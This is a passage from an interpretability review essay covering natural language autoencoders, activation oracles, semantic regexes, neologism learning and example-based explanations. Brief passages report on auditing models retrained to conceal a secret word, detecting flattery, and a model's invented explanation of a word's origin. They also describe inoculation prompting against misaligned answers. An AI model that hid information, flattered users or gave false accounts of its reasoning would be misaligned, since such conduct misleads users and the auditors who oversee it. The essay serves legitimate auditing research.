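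Developers produce many versions of a model, and training a verbalizer for each would be expensive. However, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an NLA works on lightly retrained versions of its original model with little loss in FVE. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to 12 models retrained to conceal a word, and the descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

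A verbalizer can sometimes label SAE features too. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a verbalizer a feature's direction instead of an activation, and some of the resulting labels matched the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. This method wouldn't require collecting those texts first, but Lin and Chanin call their trial "super unscientific" and don't know why it works.

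### What the loss leaves out

The loss compares two vectors and does not directly score the wording of the description. If the verbalizer wrote "lamp seven" whenever a text named a political party, and the reconstructor learned what this meant, the loss could be low even though a human reader would learn nothing. A similar problem occurred in early experiments without the warm start, where some runs degenerated into garbled text while their reconstructions improved.

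The descriptions are readable because the verbalizer starts out imitating Claude's summaries and the penalty discourages it from straying. The descriptions still have the summaries' short paragraphs and bold headings. Rewording them or translating them into French barely affects reconstruction, so they probably don't depend on a hidden code, although the quality of the writing declines steadily during training. The verbalizer also can't copy the whole source text, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

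The loss also doesn't check whether a description is true, so it can fail to penalize a false addition, as Šekrst and Geld argue. The warm start doesn't train the verbalizer to be accurate about the model's internals either, because Claude never sees the activation. Claude is asked what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of the text, so the verbalizer is first trained on another model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary documents, with few chatbot conversations, hoping to make the biases more benign.

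Better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tracked scores on several tests over 500 rounds of training. All the scores rose steeply in the first 100 rounds. Reconstruction kept improving after that, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and at mentioning a plausible method for a maths problem. The researchers suggest that such details help an auditor more than they help the reconstructor, so training replaces them with others.

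They also tried rewarding truth directly, using a language model to check the descriptions against the source text. The verbalizer gained reward for each clearly true claim and lost it for each clearly false one. Using this reward throughout a long training run made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. Adding it only for the final 50 rounds avoided that problem and made them substantially more accurate. But the check covers only claims about the text, while an auditor mostly wants to know about the model.

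### Why Claude answered in Russian

The best example of free text's usefulness comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied to prompts written entirely in English in other languages, such as Russian, Arabic or Spanish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on a conversation that had ended in Russian. According to the descriptions, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian.

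The idea does not seem to have come from the prompt's mention of vodka. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" did, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

They then examined five conversations that ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched the descriptions for names of languages. In each conversation, the language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model began to use it, and references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This makes it less likely that the verbalizer simply tended to mention foreign languages.

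The model seemed to be looking for a hidden native language even where the prompt gave no plausible clue. The researchers suspected that it had learned to do this from foreign-language conversations whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had not. From such data, the model would have learned that some English prompts call for a Russian answer, and that it had to work out which ones. The researchers later found training data of exactly this kind.

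The discovery is good evidence for the diagnosis because the descriptions led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the model. Retraining without the faulty data would test more directly whether that data caused the behaviour. Because the descriptions were text, the researchers could read them without first choosing a set of features to examine, and could check the pattern across conversations with a word search.

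### Open descriptions and set questions

An activation oracle could have helped test the idea about Russian, but someone would have had to think of the question first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have. They also give more weight to an unprompted statement. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the question suggests an answer, and an oracle can answer yes because that answer sounds plausible.

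Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a summary of Karvonen and colleagues' work, describes a related risk, that an oracle may report its own inference as the model's belief. For example, a model may represent several clues that a user is Irish without representing that conclusion, and the oracle may infer it from the clues. A verbalizer isn't asked a question, which removes one source of suggestion, but it is also a capable language model and could make the same inference.

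An oracle's answer depends on how the researcher words the question. A researcher could ask, for instance, why an assistant gave a certain answer, or whether it did so out of ethical concern. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, simple rewording raised or lowered scores by about 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one of their oracles made up a theory about memorable brand names.

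Some of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for flattery of the user, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were right half the time, no better than chance. The probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" were more informative. In random pairs of one flattering case and one honest case, the oracle leaned further towards "Yes" on the flattering one 83% of the time.

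They also recommend asking the same question repeatedly. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

Questions still work better for someone who knows what to look for, since an open description may not mention it. Anthropic hopes that oracles can serve as probes "on demand", so that checking for a new property takes a written question instead of a new training run.

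Researchers can also combine the two approaches. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers further on Pan and colleagues' questions, and the resulting oracles did better than one trained on the questions alone. However, first training an oracle to predict the preceding words often worked just as well and took fewer resources. Bauer and colleagues still expect NLAs to become the better starting point, and suggest writing new training questions about topics that recur across many descriptions of the same activation.

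## The case for formal languages and new words

Labels and free text rely on ordinary English, which is often vague and may lack words for some of what a model represents. A formal language reduces this vagueness with rules for what each expression matches. Where English lacks a word for a concept, researchers can coin one and teach it to the model.

### Logical formulas

Network Dissection gave each neuron in an image model one concept from a fixed list. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) combined these concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For one neuron they found the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which matches the parts of a picture that show water but are not blue.

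Each formula's score was its intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both activate the neuron strongly and fit the formula, divided by the number that do either. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on 100 pixels, and 300 pixels fit "water OR river", including 90 of those 100. The IoU is 90/310 = 0.29. Adding "AND NOT blue" leaves 120 pixels, including 80 of the 100, so the IoU rises to 80/140 = 0.57. The longer formula loses ten correct pixels but excludes 170 wrong ones.

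There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search kept only the ten best at each step and extended those with further concepts. Mu and Andreas ran it on 512 neurons in a model trained to recognise scenes, using a list of 1,105 concepts. The average IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, a clear improvement but still a poor fit. One neuron had the single-concept label "bullring", but its formula showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

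Mu and Andreas also tried the method on a language model that predicted whether one sentence contradicts another. According to its formula, one neuron fired when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the model towards answering "contradiction". Such formulas reveal shortcuts, and they used them to write inputs that changed the model's answers in predictable ways.

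A formula can only use the concepts on the list. The neuron labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" was detecting vertical rails, for which the list had no entry. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets researchers name any concept and uses a second model to mark where it appears in the images. The original method also considered only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) fits formulas to several ranges of activation instead.

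One advantage of formulas is that a computer can prove it has found the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that does this for image models in about the time the older search takes. When concepts overlapped, they found that 10 to 40% of the older search's formulas were not the best available. English descriptions have no such guarantee because nobody can list all the candidates.

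### Semantic regexes

Programmers search text with regular expressions, patterns such as "colou?r", which matches both "color" and "colour". These patterns match characters, but many features respond to meanings. Boggust and colleagues therefore designed semantic regexes, the notation used earlier for the party-colour feature. They examined thousands of features by hand and added a component to the language whenever they found a recurring pattern it couldn't express. They stopped when the language could describe every feature they had examined.

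The language has three basic components:

- `[:symbol Green:]` matches the exact string "Green". As a description of the party-colour feature, it would miss the Red Party.
- `[:lexeme green:]` matches forms of the same word, such as "green", "greens" and "greener".
- `[:field color:]` matches any colour, so it covers all the parties named after colours, but also green apples.

Modifiers restrict or combine these components:

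- Context, as in `@{:context political party names:}([:field color:])`, excludes the apples and the senator's red tie.
- Composition puts components in sequence or offers alternatives. `[:field color:]([:symbol Party:]|[:symbol Alliance:])` matches "Green Party" and "Green Alliance".
- A question mark makes a component optional. `[:field color:][:symbol Left:]?[:symbol Party:]` matches "Green Party" and "Green Left Party".

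The context pattern is the best of these for the party-colour feature. The sequences also match the word "Party", on which the feature does not fire.

Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a pattern for each feature from its ten most activating excerpts. They compared these patterns with longer English labels from Paulo and colleagues' method and shorter ones from OpenAI's. They tested 100 features per layer from one SAE set for GPT-2 and two for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

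| | Semantic regexes | Longer English | Shorter English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 41 | 139 | 55 |
| Detection score, GPT-2 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Detection score, Gemma, 16,000 features per layer | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Detection score, Gemma, 65,000 features per layer | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Identical description from a new sample of excerpts | 33.6% | 0.0% | 12.2% |

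They conclude that the patterns are as accurate as English. That overstates the patterns' accuracy a little, because the longer English labels had the higher average in 17 of 18 comparisons. The patterns came closest to English on a test of whether text written to fit the description activates the feature. The patterns did worse on a test of whether the description matches what the model writes when the feature is turned up (0.37 against 0.52 on GPT-2), perhaps because the pattern language describes what activates a feature and not what the feature does.

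Some of the gap may come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which had to learn the notation from a short definition and a few examples and sometimes misread it. However, the results barely changed when the larger GPT-4o wrote and judged the descriptions.

The last row of the table measures consistency. Two features that do the same job should get the same description, so that a researcher can find duplicates by searching for matching text. Two Gemma features in different layers both fired on the word "Advertisement". Their English labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but both had the pattern `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

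Features with identical descriptions can also differ. Identifying one of the 722 hand-labelled features that McCann studied takes about 9.5 bits, and the short English labels supplied about 6.65 on average. The missing 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven features. McCann adds that features in different layers cannot be the same feature, even if they share a label. Matching descriptions are therefore a reason to compare two features, but not enough to treat them as interchangeable.

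Researchers can also analyse patterns without reading them. Boggust and colleagues counted the components of patterns for 1,000 features per layer and found that patterns become longer and more abstract in later layers, with fewer lexemes and more fields. The same analysis of English labels would require someone to decide how complex each label is.

### Do people understand the patterns?

The user study in which an English label misled a participant about "expected to" also tested semantic regexes. Boggust and colleagues recruited 24 experts from their own organisation and chose 12 GPT-2 features for which both the pattern and the longer English label were accurate. Each participant saw patterns for three features and English labels for three others. Half the participants saw the patterns first. For each feature, participants were asked to write three phrases that would activate it and one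 near miss, and they produced 425 phrases and 143 near misses.

The score was the feature's strongest activation on a participant's three phrases minus its activation on the near miss. On nine of the 12 features, participants did as well or better with the patterns. One feature fired on times followed by "p.m.". Everyone who saw `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their phrases. But one person who read about hours "in the 'p.m.' format" thought this meant any time in the evening and left out "p.m.".

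English labels were substantially better for two features. One of these features fired on days of the week in full sentences. The pattern `[:field days of the week:]` led many people to write only "Monday", which activated the feature weakly. The English label mentioned "specific events", so people wrote longer phrases that worked better.

Participants had only a brief introduction to the notation, yet they asked more questions about the English labels. This is some evidence against Huang and colleagues' worry that formal descriptions require special training. But the study doesn't separate the effect of formality from the effect of brevity. The English labels came from the method whose labels are typically more than three times as long as the patterns, and their extra details caused several of the mistakes. A short English label such as "a time followed by 'p.m.'" might have worked just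 as well.

### How precise the patterns are

A formal language specifies how the parts of a description combine, but the parts can still be vague. `[:field musician:]` described a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, but a reader could reasonably expect the feature to fire on "guitarist" too. In the party-colour pattern, `[:field color:]` doesn't settle whether a Rainbow Party counts. The language also leaves open whether `[:symbol fruit:]` matches "Fruit".

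Mu and Andreas's formulas avoid this problem because annotators have marked the exact pixels that count as "water". That precision requires a fixed list of annotated concepts. A semantic regex can name any category, but it lacks that precision.

Boggust and colleagues suggest refining the language, for example with `[:field musician.name:]`, or testing each pattern and revising it. Even without these changes, the notation limits vagueness to marked parts of a pattern. A reader of `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` knows that "p.m." is required and that only "time" is open to interpretation.

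Formal notation helps less when a feature responds to many unrelated things, because the pattern becomes a long list of alternatives with no common idea. The notation also can't supply a missing concept, because the names of fields and contexts are in English.

### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers need new words, or neologisms, both for machine concepts and for human concepts that they want models to learn. Their argument has four main steps:

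1. People and machines divide up the world differently. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. It may have recognised a pattern for which people had no concept. Even where people and machines seem to share a concept, such as positive sentiment, it may cover different cases.
2. Understanding and controlling a model are therefore problems of communication. People must be able to refer to the model's concepts and convey their own.
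3. Communication needs a middle level of detail. The full computation is too detailed to be useful, while a remark about a program's general style of play is too vague to predict much. Words that survive in a language, such as "doomscroll", are specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse.
4. Existing words do this job badly for unfamiliar concepts. A familiar word encourages people to assume that the machine's concept matches theirs, and a long description is hard to reuse or combine with other words.

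Hewitt and colleagues respond to the objection that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. They argue that models still react to changes in a prompt that seem meaningless to people, and that a model with superhuman abilities is likely to have more unfamiliar concepts. They also respond to people who would rather map every circuit in the network. Biologists, they say, have mapped every connection in a worm's nervous system, but the map alone was not enough for them to understand the worm.

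The most serious objection to coining words is that English can already describe any concept, given enough words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but compare it to living without the word "house" and having to give a definition every time. People also couldn't form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin words, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title, because a new word defined in English still relies on the existing vocabulary.

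The stronger conclusion would require concepts that no English description can convey. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, and conjecture that few or none of them are vital to how models behave. If they are wrong, a new word would let people refer to an alien concept, but not understand it. There is little evidence either way, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the search for such concepts as underexplored.

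### Teaching a model a new word

Each token in a model's vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up when the token appears in its input. In neologism learning, researchers add a token for a concept, copy its starting embedding from an unrelated word, and freeze the rest of the model. They then train the new embedding on requests such as "Can brain cells move? Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new token. Each request comes with a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected one that does not. Because the rest of the model is frozen, it behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

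Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, use a loss that can be written as

L = −log σ(β(*c* − *r*)) − log σ(β*c*)

where *c* is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response, *r* is the same for the rejected response, σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and β is 0.2. At the start, *c* and *r* are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. If *c* rises to 5 and *r* falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.44. If *c* falls to −5 and *r* to −15, the gap between the responses is the same, but the loss is 1.44. The second term thus prevents the embedding from succeeding merely by making the rejected response even less likely than the chosen one.

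In most of the position paper's own experiments, Hewitt and colleagues taught human concepts to Gemma. Without a new token, the model never complied when they asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. It complied much more often when a trained token replaced the word "ensure" in the request. Another token made Gemma's answers more varied. Without it, when asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, the model favoured 5 and 7 so heavily that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right one.

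In another experiment, Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between high and low scores. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma wrote effusive ones, which it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. Its answers to requests for the opposite averaged 3.2 and included a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe.

### Asking the model for a definition

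Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked models to explain the new words. They taught Gemma 3 4B words for seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. Although its training contained no definitions, the model said the word for wrong answers described responses with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

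To test a definition, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured

(score with definition − ordinary score) / (score of training examples − ordinary score).

A result of 100% means the definition changes behaviour as much as expected from the training examples. The new words averaged 92%. Descriptions that another model, Gemini, compiled from Gemma's answers to 12 questions averaged 83%, while the best single-word synonyms averaged 39%.

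Some synonyms worked even though they made little sense to people. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4.

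Gemma's explanation for choosing "lack" was false. It described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms on that basis. A definition can therefore influence behaviour in the right way even when the model's explanation of the definition's origin is invented.

Some of the other synonyms may reflect the embedding's starting point. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for an accurate answer closed 27% of the gap. The word for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and the model defined it as "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", none of which had much effect. "Lack" is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't resemble "accurate" and because another odd suggestion, "record", left the number of sentences unchanged.

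The test also can't show that two expressions mean the same thing. For example, gibberish and plausible falsehoods can both count as wrong answers. The training examples were factually wrong answers to the questions, but the compiled description was an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters. That description still scored 127%, higher than the new word.

### New words against plain instructions

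A new word may offer little if the concept already has an English name. Park and colleagues taught Mistral 7B one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The first closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for a plain instruction, and the second closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7%. Using the two words together reduced these figures to 84.5% and 23.4%, which weakens the claim that new words combine as ordinary ones do. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues averaged only 52% on combinations when they trained each word in a single sentence pattern, but varying the patterns raised this to 76%.

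A better test is a concept with no convenient name. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would assign higher probability. With the word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's answers had this property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Combining the word with others for "short" and "containing numbers" also worked better than giving examples (0.48 against 0.39 on their combined score). For shortness alone, examples worked better.

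Researchers can also train a new word on English definitions, as *Concept Tokens* (2026) does for concepts such as hallucination. Such a word is a convenient abbreviation for something English can already express. Putting all the definitions in the prompt sometimes had a stronger effect than using the new word, but it made the model more likely to neglect its other instructions.

New words can also be useful because users can't type them. To keep a model from adopting bad behaviour in its training data, developers sometimes add an instruction asking for that behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. Users can then bring the behaviour back by typing the instruction. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the instruction with a trained token and removed the token before deployment. In one test on reckless sports advice, typing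 the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after the older method and 0.1% after the new one. The new method failed for flattery-like agreement and harassment, and it hides behaviour without explaining it.

### How people could learn the words

A new word is useful for explanation only if people can learn what it means. Suppose researchers call the party-colour feature "polour". The name makes the feature easier to discuss, but a newcomer still needs a definition, some examples, or practice using the word. If the definition is in English, existing words were enough to explain the feature.

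Models can sometimes supply a good definition. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, studied lists of numbers written by a model instructed to love a particular animal. Training on such lists can pass the preference to another model, although the numbers never mention it. They trained 128 artificial embeddings to make a list as predictable as possible, then asked the model to put the embeddings into words. The model often produced only a generic instruction to be helpful, so they built the text one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best predicted the numbers. The final text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Checking the text against the data makes these definitions more credible, although a love of cats is easy to express in English.

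People learn most ordinary words from use, so they may be able to learn a concept that is hard to define in the same way. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test in which a model teaches a person its concept of a good response through conversation, examples or quizzes, and the person then predicts how the model will judge new responses. The neologism experiments measured how models responded to the new words and did not test whether people learned them. In chess, however, top grandmasters have learned unfamiliar concepts from positions chosen to illustrate them.

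## The case for showing examples

A set of examples can convey a concept that nobody has named. Whoever assembles the set doesn't have to decide what the examples have in common, and readers who suspect a different pattern can look for it in the same examples, whereas a label gives them only someone else's conclusion. Researchers usually write labels from examples anyway, and Goel, Kauvar and Turner say the standard way to characterise a feature is by the snippets that activate it most strongly.

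The value of showing examples depends partly on how often words fail to describe what a neuron responds to, which may be less often than one would expect. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, wrote short English descriptions of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. They generated images from the descriptions and tested the images on computer models of the neurons. In area V4, where neurons respond to combinations of form, colour and texture, the images drove 96.1% of the modelled neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Words were less effective at describing what suppresses neurons in V1, an earlier visual area.

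### Kinds of examples

The simplest kind of example is the top-activating input, which activates a feature most strongly. That single input may be atypical, so *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) uses the top ten. A sample from the whole range of activations, like the six snippets given earlier for the party-colour feature, also includes inputs that activate the feature moderately, weakly or not at all.

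A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one respect. The party-colour feature fires on "Red" in "She joined the Red Party" but not in "She joined the Red Cross", so it doesn't respond to every colour word in an organisation's name.

Researchers can also generate an image using a technique called feature visualization. They start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the activation of one unit (a neuron, or a group of neurons that respond to the same thing in different parts of the image). They hope to isolate what activates the unit, which is hard to do with photographs. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always show dogs' faces too, so researchers can't tell from them which of the two a unit responds to. But the basic method produces noisy images, and the constraints that researchers add to make them look natural also affect what they show. Researchers can check the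 generated images by comparing them with real ones. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the technique to SAE features in an image generator. For one feature, the technique produced human figures from several random starting points, and the dataset images that activated the feature also showed human figures.

Finally, a teacher can combine prototypes, which are clear cases of a concept, with counterexamples that lack it.

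### Do examples help people predict a network?

The main experiments on showing examples date from 2020 to 2023 and used image classifiers from that period or earlier. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a unit and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline, also made people faster and more confident.

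A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With a single reference image, accuracy was 73% for a photograph and 65% for a synthetic image. Showing nine images instead of one tended to improve accuracy. So did adding images that activated the unit least, which is some evidence for using counterexamples.

Synthetic images had no clear advantage over photographs on a test of causes, the kind of task they were supposed to suit. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, with a patch covering a different part in each copy. They asked 323 crowd workers to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Accuracy was 68% with synthetic reference images, 66 to 67% with photographs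 and other alternatives, and 60% with no reference images, so neither kind of picture helped much.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) then asked whether larger models and datasets make units easier to understand. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the almost ten-year-old network that the earlier experiments had used.

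Those test photographs were the ones that activated each unit most and least. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the experiment with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation, and kept the same references. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it was close to chance, so people had learned to recognise little beyond the extremes. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so the units were probably not behaving differently on the new photographs.

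Researchers have since compared other ways of making synthetic images. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 174 people took the patch test, and their accuracy depended on which visualization method made the images they saw. The user study in *VITAL* (2025) also compares methods by whether they help people predict how covering part of an image changes a unit's activity.

None of these experiments compared pictures with a written description, so they can't show which works better. In a more recent study, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people looked at five top images for each of two SAE features, wrote down the concept, and predicted activations on other images. The two features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water, took them 25 minutes on average. Reading the label "bodies of water" takes a second, so examples are a slow way to communicate a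 concept that has a familiar name.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The case for showing examples is stronger when people lack words for a network's concepts, as may happen in chess. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a model that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded these concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy was only 50 to 65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that players have no words for, although we can't tell from low scores on known concepts what has replaced them.

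AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later looked for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

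AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers took positions where two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move, and compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. For each concept, they looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations such that

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

where *z*⁺ₜ is the activation after *t* moves of the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ₜ is the activation after *t* moves of a rejected one. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Among the directions that satisfy this, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours directions with few non-zero entries. Some further condition, such as a minimum margin, has to exclude the trivial answer *v* = 0.

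Suppose the preferred activation is (2, 5, 1) and the rejected one is (2, 3, 4). The direction (0, 1, 0) fits this comparison because it scores the preferred activation higher, 5 to 3, while (0, 0, 1) is ruled out because it scores the preferred activation lower, 1 to 4. Each further comparison rules out more directions.

The researchers first tested on a machine whether the resulting directions were useful for teaching. For each concept, they collected prototypes, positions in which the same direction favoured AlphaZero's plan. They then trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves in these positions, on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the concepts shown in detail, training on prototypes helped the earlier version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

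The novelty filter compared each direction with the activations that AlphaZero's network produces on its own games and on grandmasters' games. The researchers kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. The filter measures what is missing from recorded human games, which is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for what people don't know.

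The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the prototypes, usually four per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
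| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, so that Black would attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour lets White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this trade if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but is lost otherwise. The two cases form a minimal pair, and they show what the plan depends on more clearly than the researchers' summary, which refers to tactical motifs that exploit weaknesses for strategic goals. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and called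 an idea in another of its puzzles "not natural".

Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, since it had only four participants and each studied different concepts. They add that the puzzles may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. Training the machine student on random positions provided a check on that kind of explanation, but the grandmasters had no such comparison. The study also measured whether the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero on puzzles, not how they performed in later games. The grandmasters were exceptionally good at finding patterns in chess positions, and the researchers expect that other people may need different teaching.

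### One neuron, three meanings

The main objection to examples is that they can suggest a clear pattern that isn't there. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meanings of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had seen only one of these lists would have felt confident about what the neuron responds to, and would probably have been wrong.

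The researchers then had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but also in 82% of those that lay furthest along a random direction in the activation space. They both found one in 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets.

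The paper gives three reasons for this. First, each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, so the top sentences come from a different region for each dataset. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Third, people are prone to see patterns. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

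Some of the structure was real. Within a single dataset, for 23 to 30% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. This held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than expected by chance.

SAE features fire much more selectively than BERT's neurons, so the illusion may be weaker for them. However, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that labels for SAE features score about as well when the underlying model has random parameters as when it has been trained. A tidy set of examples can therefore reflect regularities in the text rather than anything the model learned. The choice of dataset also limits which theories about a feature will look plausible, even if the examples themselves don't commit the researcher to any theory.

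### Sampling across the range

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. A second remedy is to show images that activate a feature less strongly. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a feature whose top-activating images all contain a tennis ball. At lower activations, the images show green surfaces and lines like those on a tennis court, often with no ball. Someone who saw only the top images would call the feature a tennis-ball detector.

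Current methods differ in how much of a feature's activation range their examples cover. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses for comparison a method that draws 15 examples at random from the 1,000 strongest, which can still miss the weak activations of a feature that fires often. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* shows a language model some of the documents that activate a feature most and least. As a test, it has a model predict how strongly groups of documents from different levels activate the feature.

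Examples that activate a neuron weakly are harder to interpret. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include stories of other voyages and steam engines. Some seemed to have nothing to do with ships. The neuron was often predicting the word "boat", but the tool displayed only the text before each activation, so the reader couldn't see the connection.

### The reader's unstated rule

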